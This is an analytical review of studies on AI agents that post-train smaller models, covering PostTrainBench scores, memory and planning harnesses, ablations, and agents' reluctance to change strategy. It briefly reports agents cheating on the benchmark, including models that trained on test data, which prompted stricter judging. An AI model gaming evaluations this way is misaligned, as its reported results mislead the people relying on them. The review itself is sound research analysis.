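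A time limit on the command stopped the training after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it had completed 9,646 of 25,398 steps, or 38 percent. The progress display showed an estimated nine hours remaining, so the whole job would have taken almost 15 hours, but the agent had only ten.

The agent could have found this out within five minutes of starting to train. Each step took about 2.1 seconds, so it could have multiplied that time by the number of steps and compared the total with its timer, which showed how much of its ten hours was left.

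After one pass through the reduced set of 20,000 examples, the model solved 28.7 percent of 150 problems. In the last hour, the agent trained on 30,000 examples with two passes, and the model solved 37.3 percent. The last two attempts differed in both the number of examples and the number of passes, so the agent couldn't tell which change had helped. The gain of 13 problems could also be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in nine if their results were independent.

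Most of the visible loss came from poor time planning. The first attempt used more than half of the budget, and the agent apparently kept nothing from it. At 16 examples per step, the model had trained on about 154,000 examples when the command stopped, more than twice the 60,000 (two passes through 30,000) in the last attempt. If the agent had saved checkpoints, it could have tested the latest one.

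The dataset was not necessarily too large, either. The last attempt processed its 60,000 examples in less than 48 minutes, at least 2.8 times as fast as the first attempt. At that speed, one pass through all 203,178 examples would have taken less than 2 hours and 45 minutes if they were similar in length. After the first failure, the agent had planned to process more examples at a time, which may explain the faster training.

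The agent also reduced the data by capping the number of examples the training program used, apparently without choosing the best ones. If much of the full set was useless for HumanEval, a careful selection of 30,000 examples might have scored higher than 37.3 percent. The difference can't be calculated from the record because the agent never compared two selections of the same size, which it could have done in the hours it spent on the first attempt.

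### Unused time and extra tokens

Agents usually stopped before their ten hours ran out, many of them long before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. Within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues also tried giving agents 20 hours, but abandoned the experiment because the agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

More time helped some agents more than others. After one hour, average scores were around 10 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the time limit. An agent that stops at three hours may be right that it has no better ideas, so the correlation between time and score doesn't prove that forcing it to continue would help.

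The same experiments offer some evidence on context exhaustion. When Rank and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-5.1 Codex Max from medium to high, it used nearly twice as many tokens per run (1.89 million instead of 0.96 million) and its score fell from 19.7 to 17.2. They suspect that the extra tokens forced the harness to compact the history more often. But GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 13.8 to 17.8 at the high setting, where it used 29.1 million tokens per run, 2.8 times as many as at medium. If compaction lowered the first model's score, the second model either lost less from it or gained more from the additional work.

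### Scores since March

PostTrainBench 1.1, released in July 2026, protects better against cheating. Its scores are not strictly comparable with those from the earlier version. GPT-5.4 went from 20.2 in March to 19.0 in a later list. Its results on four of the seven benchmarks are the same in both lists, but its function calling score fell from 31.1 to 23.6 percent. Stricter judging of old runs would explain this pattern better than a weaker agent would.

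The later list comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper about a system for automated post-training. For three of the four agents in both papers, the list matches the official version 1.1 results that Gao and colleagues reproduce. The results for the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, are 32.9 and 33.8. The next table shows three successive OpenAI models from the list, all in the Codex harness.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official models |
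|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 28.0 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 13.9 | 19.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 27.3 | 48.9 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 48.2 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 9.6 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 23.6 | 56.1 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Weighted score | 19.0 | 27.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66 percent of the average gap, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5.4. It also passed the 30 points that Rank and colleagues expected to be fairly easy to reach. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so today's strongest agents may well do better.

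The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official ones at function calling and came close in programming, but they closed only 21 percent of the gap in competition mathematics and 36 percent in creative writing. Better data might close more of the gap, but a small model may need far more than ten hours of training to solve competition problems, whatever data it trains on. Rank and colleagues think that matching the official models will probably require *distillation* (training the target model on a stronger model's answers), reinforcement learning, or some new method.

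### The same test with the datasets already downloaded

Gao and colleagues ran four frontier agents for a November 2026 paper. They had a less powerful GPU than the official benchmark requires and used Codex with added instructions for planning and training. They downloaded in advance the datasets on the benchmark's official resource list and those that other agents had used in published runs. Their results can be compared with one another but not directly with the official ones.

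| Agent | Score | Score on the shorter variant | Training rounds in 28 tasks | Rounds with an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 44.0 | 586 | 112 (19%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 | 522 | 108 (21%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 | 140 | 57 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 62.9 | 202 | 98 (49%) |

Downloading the datasets in advance removed much of the need to search the web, yet all four agents still scored far below the official models' 51.1. Most of the remaining gap therefore can't be explained by agents failing to find datasets that other agents had found. The agents still had to choose among the datasets, and there may be better ones that no earlier agent had found. The weaker GPU may also have lowered the scores.

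All four agents completed at least one training run on every task, so they no longer failed at the mechanics of training. They used their attempts differently. GPT-5.4 ran many small experiments, some with only a few hundred examples, and averaged 21 rounds per task, while GLM-5.2 averaged five.

A low rate of improvement is partly a result of making many attempts. As with the last attempts in RSIBench-Data, noise alone would make the kth of several equally good rounds beat every earlier one with probability 1/k. With n rounds, the expected number of new best scores would be

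1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 3.6 for 21 rounds, or roughly 102 over 28 tasks. GPT-5.4 had 112. For GLM-5.2 the same calculation gives 64, and it had 57. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better than chance, with 98 improvements where noise would have produced about 73. The calculation assumes that a round counts as an improvement only if it beats all the earlier ones, and that the first round always counts. On that assumption, the figures for the other three agents are little evidence that they learned from their earlier rounds.

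DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also relied less on data from the web. In 10 of its runs it used distillation, running a larger model to produce the answers. GLM-5.2 did this twice, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Six of the ten DeepSeek runs were on medical conversations and creative writing, where a good answer has many qualities and a stronger model can supply examples that show all of them at once. The benchmark allows distillation if the larger model runs locally. The best score in the table therefore partly reflects skill at producing data, and may overstate how well the agent gathers it.

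### A shorter variant on a different scale

The last column of scores in that table comes from PostTrainBench-Lite, which OpenAI introduced in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. It leaves out Gemma-3-4B and keeps four benchmarks (AIME 2025, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval), which makes 12 tasks, and it gives the agent five hours for each. The reward for a task is

(trained − untrained) / (official − untrained),

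with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The final score is the average in percent, so an agent would get 100 if it matched the official models on all 12 tasks.

Most of the difference between GPT-5.5's score of 53.0 here and its 27.8 on the full benchmark comes from the different scales. A score of 27.8 on the full benchmark means that the agent closed 46 percent of the average gap, which is not far from 53. The shorter variant's limit at 1 also affects the comparison, because any surplus above it is lost. On the full benchmark, an agent that beats the official models at function calling can make up for weak mathematics.

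### What a final score combines

A PostTrainBench score depends on the agent's data, its training settings, how much compute it had time to use, how well it debugged, and the harness it ran in. In Rank and colleagues' March results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in Codex and 7.7 in the open-source harness OpenCode, which is barely above the untrained models' score. The OpenCode figure comes from a single run per task, but the 12-point gap is too large to ignore, and both harnesses gave the agent access to the same web.

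The contributions of data and training settings can't simply be added up, because the value of good data depends on the settings. Suppose a target model trained with the correct settings scores 30 on poor data and 50 on good data. With the wrong marker for the end of a text, it never stops writing and scores 5 in both cases. An agent that starts with poor data and the wrong marker can gain 45 points by fixing both. If it improves the data first, the data seem to contribute nothing and the marker all 45 points. If it corrects the marker first, the marker contributes 25 points and the data 20. Both ways of dividing the gain are accurate.

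Agents make the problem worse when they change data and training settings in the same experiment. *TrainExplorer* gives the example of an agent that added examples with worked reasoning and also began packing several short examples into each training sequence. Such an agent might keep a harmful dataset because an unrelated change in settings improved the result.

The choice of algorithm explains less of the difference between agents. Rank and colleagues report that every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers, though they were free to use other methods. Some Claude models added reinforcement learning as a second stage, but most agents spent their effort on data preparation and settings. So the differences probably reflect data work to some extent, along with technical skill.

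Gao and colleagues give a rough breakdown of these faults from 100 runs by frontier models on other post-training tasks, with a five-hour limit and suitable data already downloaded. In 23 runs, the trained model failed to stop properly because of the end-of-text marker. The agent used too little training data in 22 runs, and synthetic examples made up most of the data in 22 runs. Four runs delivered no final model. The stopping failures and missing models have nothing to do with the quality of the sources, and using too little data is a poor decision about data that was available. The researchers chose to look for only these four faults, so the counts don't show how often the agents picked the wrong dataset.

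The comparison with official models is also difficult to interpret because the agents had only ten hours and one benchmark to improve. Developers spend thousands of GPU hours on post-training, and they want a model that can hold a conversation, write code, work in several languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agents' limited computing makes the official score harder to reach, although working on a single benchmark makes it easier. A better comparison would be a skilled person with the same ten hours and GPU, but Rank and colleagues report no such result.

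Researchers could isolate the effect of the data by training the same base model on each agent's final training set with one fixed recipe, as Curation-Bench does for data selected from a prepared pool. If the agents' ranking stayed the same, data would be a likely explanation for their scores. If the weaker agents' datasets worked just as well as the others, the cause would be training and debugging.

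### Agents at work inside laboratories

Laboratories that use agents every day can observe them on a wider range of work, without a single benchmark's time limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

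Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those involving code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

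Of these categories, the closest to data gathering is building environments for training and evaluation, which had a success rate of 29 percent according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents in AutoDataBench had to write similar environments. The low rate is consistent with their difficulties, but it may also reflect ordinary software problems. OpenAI's September report does not separate out data gathering either. It sorted agents' activity into six phases of research, one of which combined building code with building datasets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

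OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at judging the quality of data, code and scientific writing, according to the iXBT article. Those who worked on post-training also said people came up with all the main ideas in their part of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. These opinions are weaker evidence than a blind comparison of datasets, but they come from people who see the agents' work every day.

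The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed as the models improved. If a researcher cleans a dataset because they don't trust an agent to do it, the success rates exclude a task the agent would probably have failed. A rise from 23 to 46 percent could understate the agents' progress if researchers now give them harder work, or overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid delegating.

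## Whether better memory, workflows and training remove the failures

Most of the scores so far measure how often agents fail, not why. One way to look for causes is to add a possible remedy and run the agent again. If the same model scores higher once its harness keeps a record of earlier attempts, lost information was part of the problem. If the score doesn't change, either the failures have another cause or the agent didn't use the record.

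This reasoning is reliable only when nothing else changes, and remedies usually come with other changes. A harness that keeps a better record often also has longer instructions, uses more tokens and makes more attempts, any of which could raise the score. Researchers therefore also run *ablations*, in which they remove one component from a finished system and measure how much worse it does.

### How DataMaster divides the job

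Du and colleagues built DataMaster to search for the best data state while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. The system breaks the job into a tree of short pieces of work, called *nodes*.

In a search node, the agent looks for new sources but doesn't do any training. It writes queries based on the task, the data format and earlier failures, inspects what it finds, and discards duplicates and anything from the benchmark itself. It then records the location, format and relevance of each remaining source in a shared pool.

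In a build node, the agent turns entries from the pool into a training set. It chooses sources and proportions, cleans and converts the records, and writes the program that feeds them to the training script. Fixed software then trains the target model and returns a score. Up to five build nodes follow each search node, each using the same pool in a different way. A controller then decides whether to keep refining that branch or to search again.

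A shared record stores what the agent found or built at each node, how the result scored and what went wrong. A new node starts with the records of its parent and siblings, and the agent can look up the rest. If, at a search node in the mathematics example, the agent rejected a dataset because it contained test questions, a new child or sibling of that node would start with that information. The agent would have to look it up when working on any other node.

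The system also has to decide which branch gets the next share of the budget. It tries every new branch once. After that, it rates a branch with N completed nodes and an average result of r as

r + c × √(ln P / N),

where P is the number of completed nodes under the branch's parent. The second term favours branches that the system has seldom tried, and c falls from 1.41 to 0.5 as the budget runs out. Suppose one branch has averaged 0.8 over ten nodes and another 0.4 over two, so P is 12. Early on, the ratings are about 1.5 and 2.0, so the system explores the weaker branch. Late in the run they are 1.05 and 0.96, and it returns to the stronger one.

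The whole job came to 2.7 million tokens, but the average node took in about 59,000. No node has to hold more than a small part of the job in its context window, but the record has to contain everything a later node needs.

### DataMaster's results

Du and colleagues tested DataMaster on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. Each competition comes with its own data, and agents can win medals by beating set scores. DataMaster's best attempt won a medal in 15 of the 22 competitions (68.18 percent), compared with 35.91 percent for the starting programs. The difference is 32.27 percentage points, which the paper reports as a gain of 32.27%. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempts, because the comparison is between one starting program and the best of about 15 trained attempts per competition.

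A much simpler method achieved most of the gain. The search agent from DatasetResearch, with Claude Code to convert the data it found, won 13 medals and took 72 minutes per competition. DataMaster won 15 medals, but it took 12 hours and used 70 times as many input tokens. Ten of DataMaster's medals were gold, compared with six of the search agent's.

Du and colleagues used only one of PostTrainBench's four base models, Qwen3-1.7B. The trained models had an unweighted average of 31.17 over the seven benchmarks, up from 8.47 before training, while the official model averaged 46.91. On GPQA, the trained model scored 31.02 percent and the official one 30.35 percent, a difference of three questions out of 448.

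Du and colleagues also gave DataMaster's final datasets to DataFlex, a system that adjusts the data mixture during training, and the resulting models averaged 19.09. Both systems started from the same data, so the 12-point gap between them must come from how they trained on it. Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that data quality matters more than how a system schedules the data in training.

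The structure also did not work well for every agent. When GPT-5.4 replaced GLM-5, the average fell from 31.17 to 14.64. GPT-5.4 made 11.3 tool calls per node, compared with 40.7 for GLM-5, and may have done too little work at each node.

### What happens without a record

For their ablations, Du and colleagues ran four versions of DataMaster on ten of the competitions.

| Version | Medals at the start | Medals at the end | Gold medals at the end | Attempts that beat the starting program (%) |
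|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 9 | 8 | 70.0 |
| Without search nodes | 5 | 8 | 7 | 72.4 |
| Without build nodes | 6 | 7 | 5 | 52.4 |
| Without the shared record | 5 | 5 | 2 | 28.6 |

Without the record, the system won no more medals than it started with. Ten competitions is a small sample. If the record made no difference, a gap as large as nine medals to five would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The last column is stronger evidence because it covers many attempts per competition.

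So later attempts at data work depend heavily on what earlier ones found. But losing the record handicaps DataMaster much more than an ordinary agent, because a DataMaster node starts with a fresh context and has no other way to learn from earlier nodes, while an ordinary agent still has its recent history in context. The dependence therefore doesn't show that ordinary agents fail for lack of a record.

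*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a log and written procedures for each stage of the job to an ordinary coding agent. The agent has to inspect the benchmark's question format and scoring before it formats any data. After a validation step, it trains on the data, rebuilds it, or goes back to choose different sources. It logs its reasons, data, settings, result and next step after each round.

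On PostTrainBench, these additions raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.21 to 26.94 in the Codex harness and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.13 to 19.58 in OpenCode. But GPT-5.4's score in Codex fell by a point when the target model was Gemma-3-4B. Yu and colleagues ran their ablations with GPT-5.4 on another target model, Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 26.7 |
| All procedures | 32.6 |
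| Without the data procedure | 29.1 |
| Without the log and planning | 24.1 |
| Without the evaluation procedure | 24.0 |
| Without the training procedure | 20.2 |

Three of the four incomplete versions did worse than the plain agent, which had no procedures. The four versions' losses relative to the complete system add up to 33.0 points, but the complete system scored only 5.9 points higher than the plain agent. The parts evidently depend on one another, so adding a log alone would gain less than the 8.5 points lost by removing it.

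The agent's actions show more clearly what the log is for. Without the log and planning, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6 to 19.6 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing track of practical details, such as which checkpoint to test and which model server was running. The agent also passed only 30 trained models on to evaluation, compared with 111 in the complete system. The information it lost concerned files and programs more than judgements about data.

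The data procedure also helped mainly with preparation. With it, the agent cleaned datasets 95 times instead of 71, and 7.2 percent of training commands failed instead of 12.7 percent. The agent looked for new sources about as often with the procedure (18 times) as without it (17 times).

*Gödel Forest* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of shared memory, using the benchmark RSIBench-Data. Three agents worked in parallel on the same task, and each posted lessons of about 100 tokens that the others could read. Each lesson recorded the idea tested, the change in score, the likely cause and a rule for next time.

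In one run, an agent found that its target model never stopped writing when trained on every turn of a conversation, and that training on only the last turn fixed this. The agent posted the lesson, and a second agent with the same problem adopted it. The second agent's target model then improved its score from near zero to 22 percent.

On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark where this happened, the final model solved 54 percent of the tasks with shared lessons and 47 percent when the three agents worked separately. Training cost more without sharing ($422 compared with $240), so a larger budget does not explain the advantage. But the whole-number scores suggest a test of only 100 tasks, on which two equally good models would typically differ by about seven points by chance. Zhao and colleagues also used the test tasks to choose the final model.

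### A record and a second opinion

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of help for an agent: a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that examined checkpoints on request and suggested changes. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 throughout, with one small target model and three PostTrainBench benchmarks, and ran each version of the setup three times.

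With the journal, the library and the second agent, the agent closed 75.1 percent of the gap between the untrained and official models, compared with 48.6 percent on its own. Removing only the journal lowered the result to 65.5 percent, removing only the library to 66.6 percent, and removing only the second agent to 56.8 percent. Lost information was therefore probably part of the problem, but the second agent's diagnosis of the target model's mistakes helped more than the journal did.

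Removing the journal lowered the score on HumanEval from 62.8 to 50.2 percent, but lowered the score on GSM8K by only 2.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. The agent with all three aids used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the agent without them, so the extra tokens may explain part of the overall gain.

*CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that diagnosing mistakes matters. The system keeps its data policy as a program. An agent studies tasks the target model failed, rewrites the program to supply what was missing, and then removes examples that add little. The raw data and the training recipe stay the same, and the agent doesn't search the web. The average score fell by about 7 points without the revisions based on failures, and by between 1 and 2 points without the step that removes examples.

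CurateEvo also beat earlier methods, by 3.2 points with human-annotated data and 2.7 points with raw records of user sessions. Most of that lead seems to come from a different kind of memory, a bank of notes that the system gives the finished target model to consult while it works. Without these notes, CurateEvo averaged 47.6 on the annotated data, compared with 47.2 for the best earlier result on each benchmark, and it fell slightly behind on the raw records. This ablation therefore provides no evidence about whether the agent that prepares the data needs a better memory.

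### Evidence that the agent does not act on

A journal preserves evidence, but an agent may still ignore it. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the main agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details such as settings and output format, but none of its 21 suggestions to change the overall strategy, for example by adding reinforcement learning. In one run, the journal recorded that fine-tuning had stopped helping, and the agent wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

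Lim and colleagues found the same habit in 1,338 earlier PostTrainBench runs. Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1 percent. A change of strategy meant a different training algorithm, a different sequence of training stages, or a different kind of data source, such as data the model generated itself. Swapping one public dataset for another did not count, so agents may have changed their data in more than 2.1 percent of cases.

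The researchers then took one finished run per benchmark, restarted a copy from a point partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy. The copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they asked the agent only to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. The agent had the same history in both cases, so a lack of information can't have been the only reason it didn't switch. However, the researchers chose the alternatives, so part of the gain reflects their judgement.

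In another experiment, a person steered the agent towards reinforcement learning before it began. The agent carried out the new strategy competently but stuck to it just as firmly, even repeating attempts that its journal listed as unsuccessful. Lim and colleagues suggest that recent messages crowd out larger questions as the context grows. That would be a form of context degradation, but they did not test this explanation by shortening the context.

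The habit may differ in newer models. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results in early trials or trained on test data.

*TrainExplorer*, the November 2026 paper with the later list of PostTrainBench scores, presents a system designed to break the habit. A planning agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers. To save context, it reads a short index first and opens only the entries that look useful. It then lists possible strategies for data and training. Three other agents run the experiments. One proposes a change to an earlier attempt, another writes and runs the program, and a third analyses the result. Each experiment changes only one component, so the agents can tell what caused a change in the score.

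With GLM-5.2, *TrainExplorer* scored 39.02 on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.70 for the same model in Claude Code. It changed strategy between training runs 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent in Claude Code. In ablations with Qwen3-1.7B as the target model, the complete system scored 37.77, compared with 32.51 without the planning stage and 34.22 without the rule about single changes.

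The version without that rule still had the full history of experiments and results, but it scored 3.55 points lower. If that loss is real, a complete record is less useful when each entry mixes the effects of several changes. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from seven benchmarks and one target model.

Agents seem able to carry out unfamiliar strategies but unlikely to choose one unless the harness requires it or someone names it, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment on selecting image data. *RSI-Master* (2026) assigns that choice to separate reviewing agents, which compare related experiments and guide what the other agents try next.

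### Fresh sessions every two hours

If long contexts cause the failures, an agent that regularly restarts with an empty context should avoid them. *Autoresearch for Data* (Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Hugging Face with such an agent. Claude Opus 5 had up to 11,000 hours of GPU time to find the best data mixture for training a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. It could use 24 million examples from 185 sources, import more datasets, or have another model write new questions about images, but it could not change the training code.

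Every 30 minutes, a timer checked whether a job had finished or failed. If so, it started a new agent session of at most two hours. The agent rebuilt its context from files: the rules, a structured log of every experiment, a diary of findings and ideas, and a note on what to do next. Before the session ended, the agent updated these files for the next session.

The project ran for 64 sessions. The agent trained models on 19 mixtures, and another 7 training runs failed. Each run took about 38 hours and at most four could run at once, so the work must have lasted more than a week. The best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8 to 62.8 percent. The starting mixture was the strongest that Hugging Face's researchers had found, in work that used more than 200,000 GPU hours.

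Some of the agent's work was careful. It measured how much a model's score varied between checkpoints and found that, on one benchmark, this variation was five times the error from the limited number of questions, so it averaged several checkpoints before comparing mixtures. It also traced a crash to one damaged image in a list of 12 million examples.

Other failures persisted across sessions. In one case, the agent kept a good record of its results on a science benchmark, but the results were wrong because the scoring program rejected correct answers if a line break followed the answer letter. The results contradicted the agent's expectations for three days, and it tried to fix the problem by changing the training data before it read the program and found the fault. Under the original scoring, its fifth mixture scored 64.6 percent and the starting mixture scored 69.2 percent. With the fault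 corrected, the fifth mixture scored 77.6 percent and the starting mixture scored 76.0 percent.

The files could also pass on a mistaken belief. In three sessions, the agent asked a person to change the program that writes new questions. In a later session, it discovered that it had been allowed to edit the program all along, and noted this in the diary.

The agent never settled on one way of judging its results. It had to design its own overall score, and after it began averaging checkpoints, it changed the selection four times. The final version of that score ranked the 11th mixture first, but the simple average that Drugov and colleagues used ranked the 5th mixture first, so by that measure the last 14 mixtures brought no improvement.

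The agent hardly used the tool for writing new questions because it calculated that a full day's output would make up only 0.59 percent of a typical training list. Drugov and colleagues think this was short-sighted, because several large jobs might have produced enough data to matter.

An agent can therefore do long, productive data work in short sessions. The experiment doesn't show that the short sessions caused the success, because Drugov and colleagues did not run the same project without the resets. The agent also worked mainly with prepared collections, so it did not have to search through unreliable web pages.

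### Training the skill into the model

Gao and colleagues changed the agent's model rather than the instructions and records in its context. They assembled RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 post-training tasks based on recent research papers and an existing evaluation platform. Frontier models attempted these tasks, and the researchers kept a session only if it avoided known faults, such as a wrong end-of-text marker, and produced a better target model. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the 324 remaining sessions.

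After fine-tuning, a 35-billion-parameter model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.08 to 29.95, and a 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 7.72 to 16.46. The harness and downloaded datasets stayed the same. Before fine-tuning, the larger model completed a training run on 15 of the 28 tasks and improved the target model on 11. Afterwards, it completed a run on all 28 and improved the target model on 26. Much of its gain therefore came from getting the process to work at all.

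Both filters seem to have mattered. On the shorter variant of the benchmark, the larger model scored 53.29 after training on sessions that passed both, 30.66 when sessions were checked only for faults, and 26.13 when they were checked only for improvement. Most of the difference came from function calling, and each score covers only 12 tasks.

These gains are weak evidence about how well the trained models would handle noisy search. The researchers turned off the web search tool while they collected the sessions and again during evaluation, although the models still had general network access during evaluation. In both stages, suitable datasets were already on the machine. The models practised choosing among local datasets, preparing them and training on them, but saw no demonstrations of finding a good source through a search engine.

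The sessions do contain evidence about running out of context. Gao and colleagues split each session wherever the harness had compacted the history, which turned 324 sessions into 1,240 pieces. The average session therefore went through nearly three compactions in at most five hours, and every session still produced a better target model. Because only successful sessions were selected, they show that a run can succeed despite compaction, but not how often compaction ruins one.

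### What the remedies recover

PostTrainBench allows a rough comparison of three remedies. The table shows what share of the average gap between the untrained and official models each agent closed, calculated from its weighted score.

| Remedy | Agent's model | Gap closed before (%) | Gap closed after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures and a log (AutoTrainess) | GPT-5.4 | 36 | 45 |
| Procedures and a log (AutoTrainess) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11 | 28 |
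| Planning and single changes (TrainExplorer) | GLM-5.2 | 55 | 72 |
| Fine-tuning (RSI-Dojo) | Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning (RSI-Dojo) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13 | 51 |

The hardware and harnesses differed between rows, so only the change within each row is a fair measure. The 35-billion-parameter model gained the most, but it began far behind and had the most basic mistakes to correct. GPT-5.4 could already run the whole process, and procedures helped it less.

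Function calling, which depends mainly on an exact format, accounts for 3.3 points of TrainExplorer's 7.3-point gain. TrainExplorer's models scored 92.0 percent on the function-calling benchmark, compared with 47.9 percent for the plain agent's models.

The remaining gap is concentrated in creative writing, where TrainExplorer closed 49 percent of it, and competition mathematics, where it closed 35 percent. It closed more than three quarters of the gap in school mathematics, science and programming. RSI-Dojo's larger model was also weak in creative writing and competition mathematics. Gao and colleagues explain that attempts at hard mathematics rarely improved the target model, so few passed the filter. In creative writing, the largest gains often came from using a stronger model's answers, but none of the training sessions demonstrated this method.

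### Web access and context length on their own

None of the studies reviewed changes only web access in a complete data-gathering task. The closest is a test of DataMaster without its search nodes, in which it won a tenth fewer medals. But each competition already supplied training data, so the agent could manage without the web, which isn't possible in PostTrainBench.

Two papers allow another comparison. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex with their procedures and let it find its own data, and it scored 26.94. Gao and colleagues ran the same model in the same harness, with the AutoTrainess procedures and many suitable datasets already downloaded, and it scored 26.21. Having the data ready did not raise the score, which suggests that finding usable datasets was not what limited GPT-5.4's performance. The comparison is loose because the papers used different GPUs and may have used different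 reasoning settings.

In the one direct test of context length, Salle and colleagues used part of PostTrainBench and changed only the point at which the harness compacted the history. The results varied too much to reveal an effect. Du and colleagues found that Codex's compaction service did not work with outside models, so runs with GLM-5.1 often hit the token limit and ended early. Running out of context can therefore stop a data-gathering run if the harness has no way to handle it.

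A better experiment would test an agent with two context window sizes, such as 200,000 and a million tokens, on both the live web and a local archive from which people had removed misleading and contaminated material. The agent's model, the target model and the training recipe would stay the same. If running out of context is the main cause of failure, the larger window should help with both sources. If noise is the main cause, the archive should help with both window sizes. If noise causes failures by filling the context, the larger window should help mostly on the live web.

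Such a test would need many runs because scores for the same agent on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of about 10 points in Lim and colleagues' experiments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, researchers would need about 63 runs with each window size. They could use the same runs to compare the live web with the archive, so one benchmark would take about 126 runs of ten hours each. Finding out whether the larger window helps more on the live web than with the archive would take about four times as many runs.
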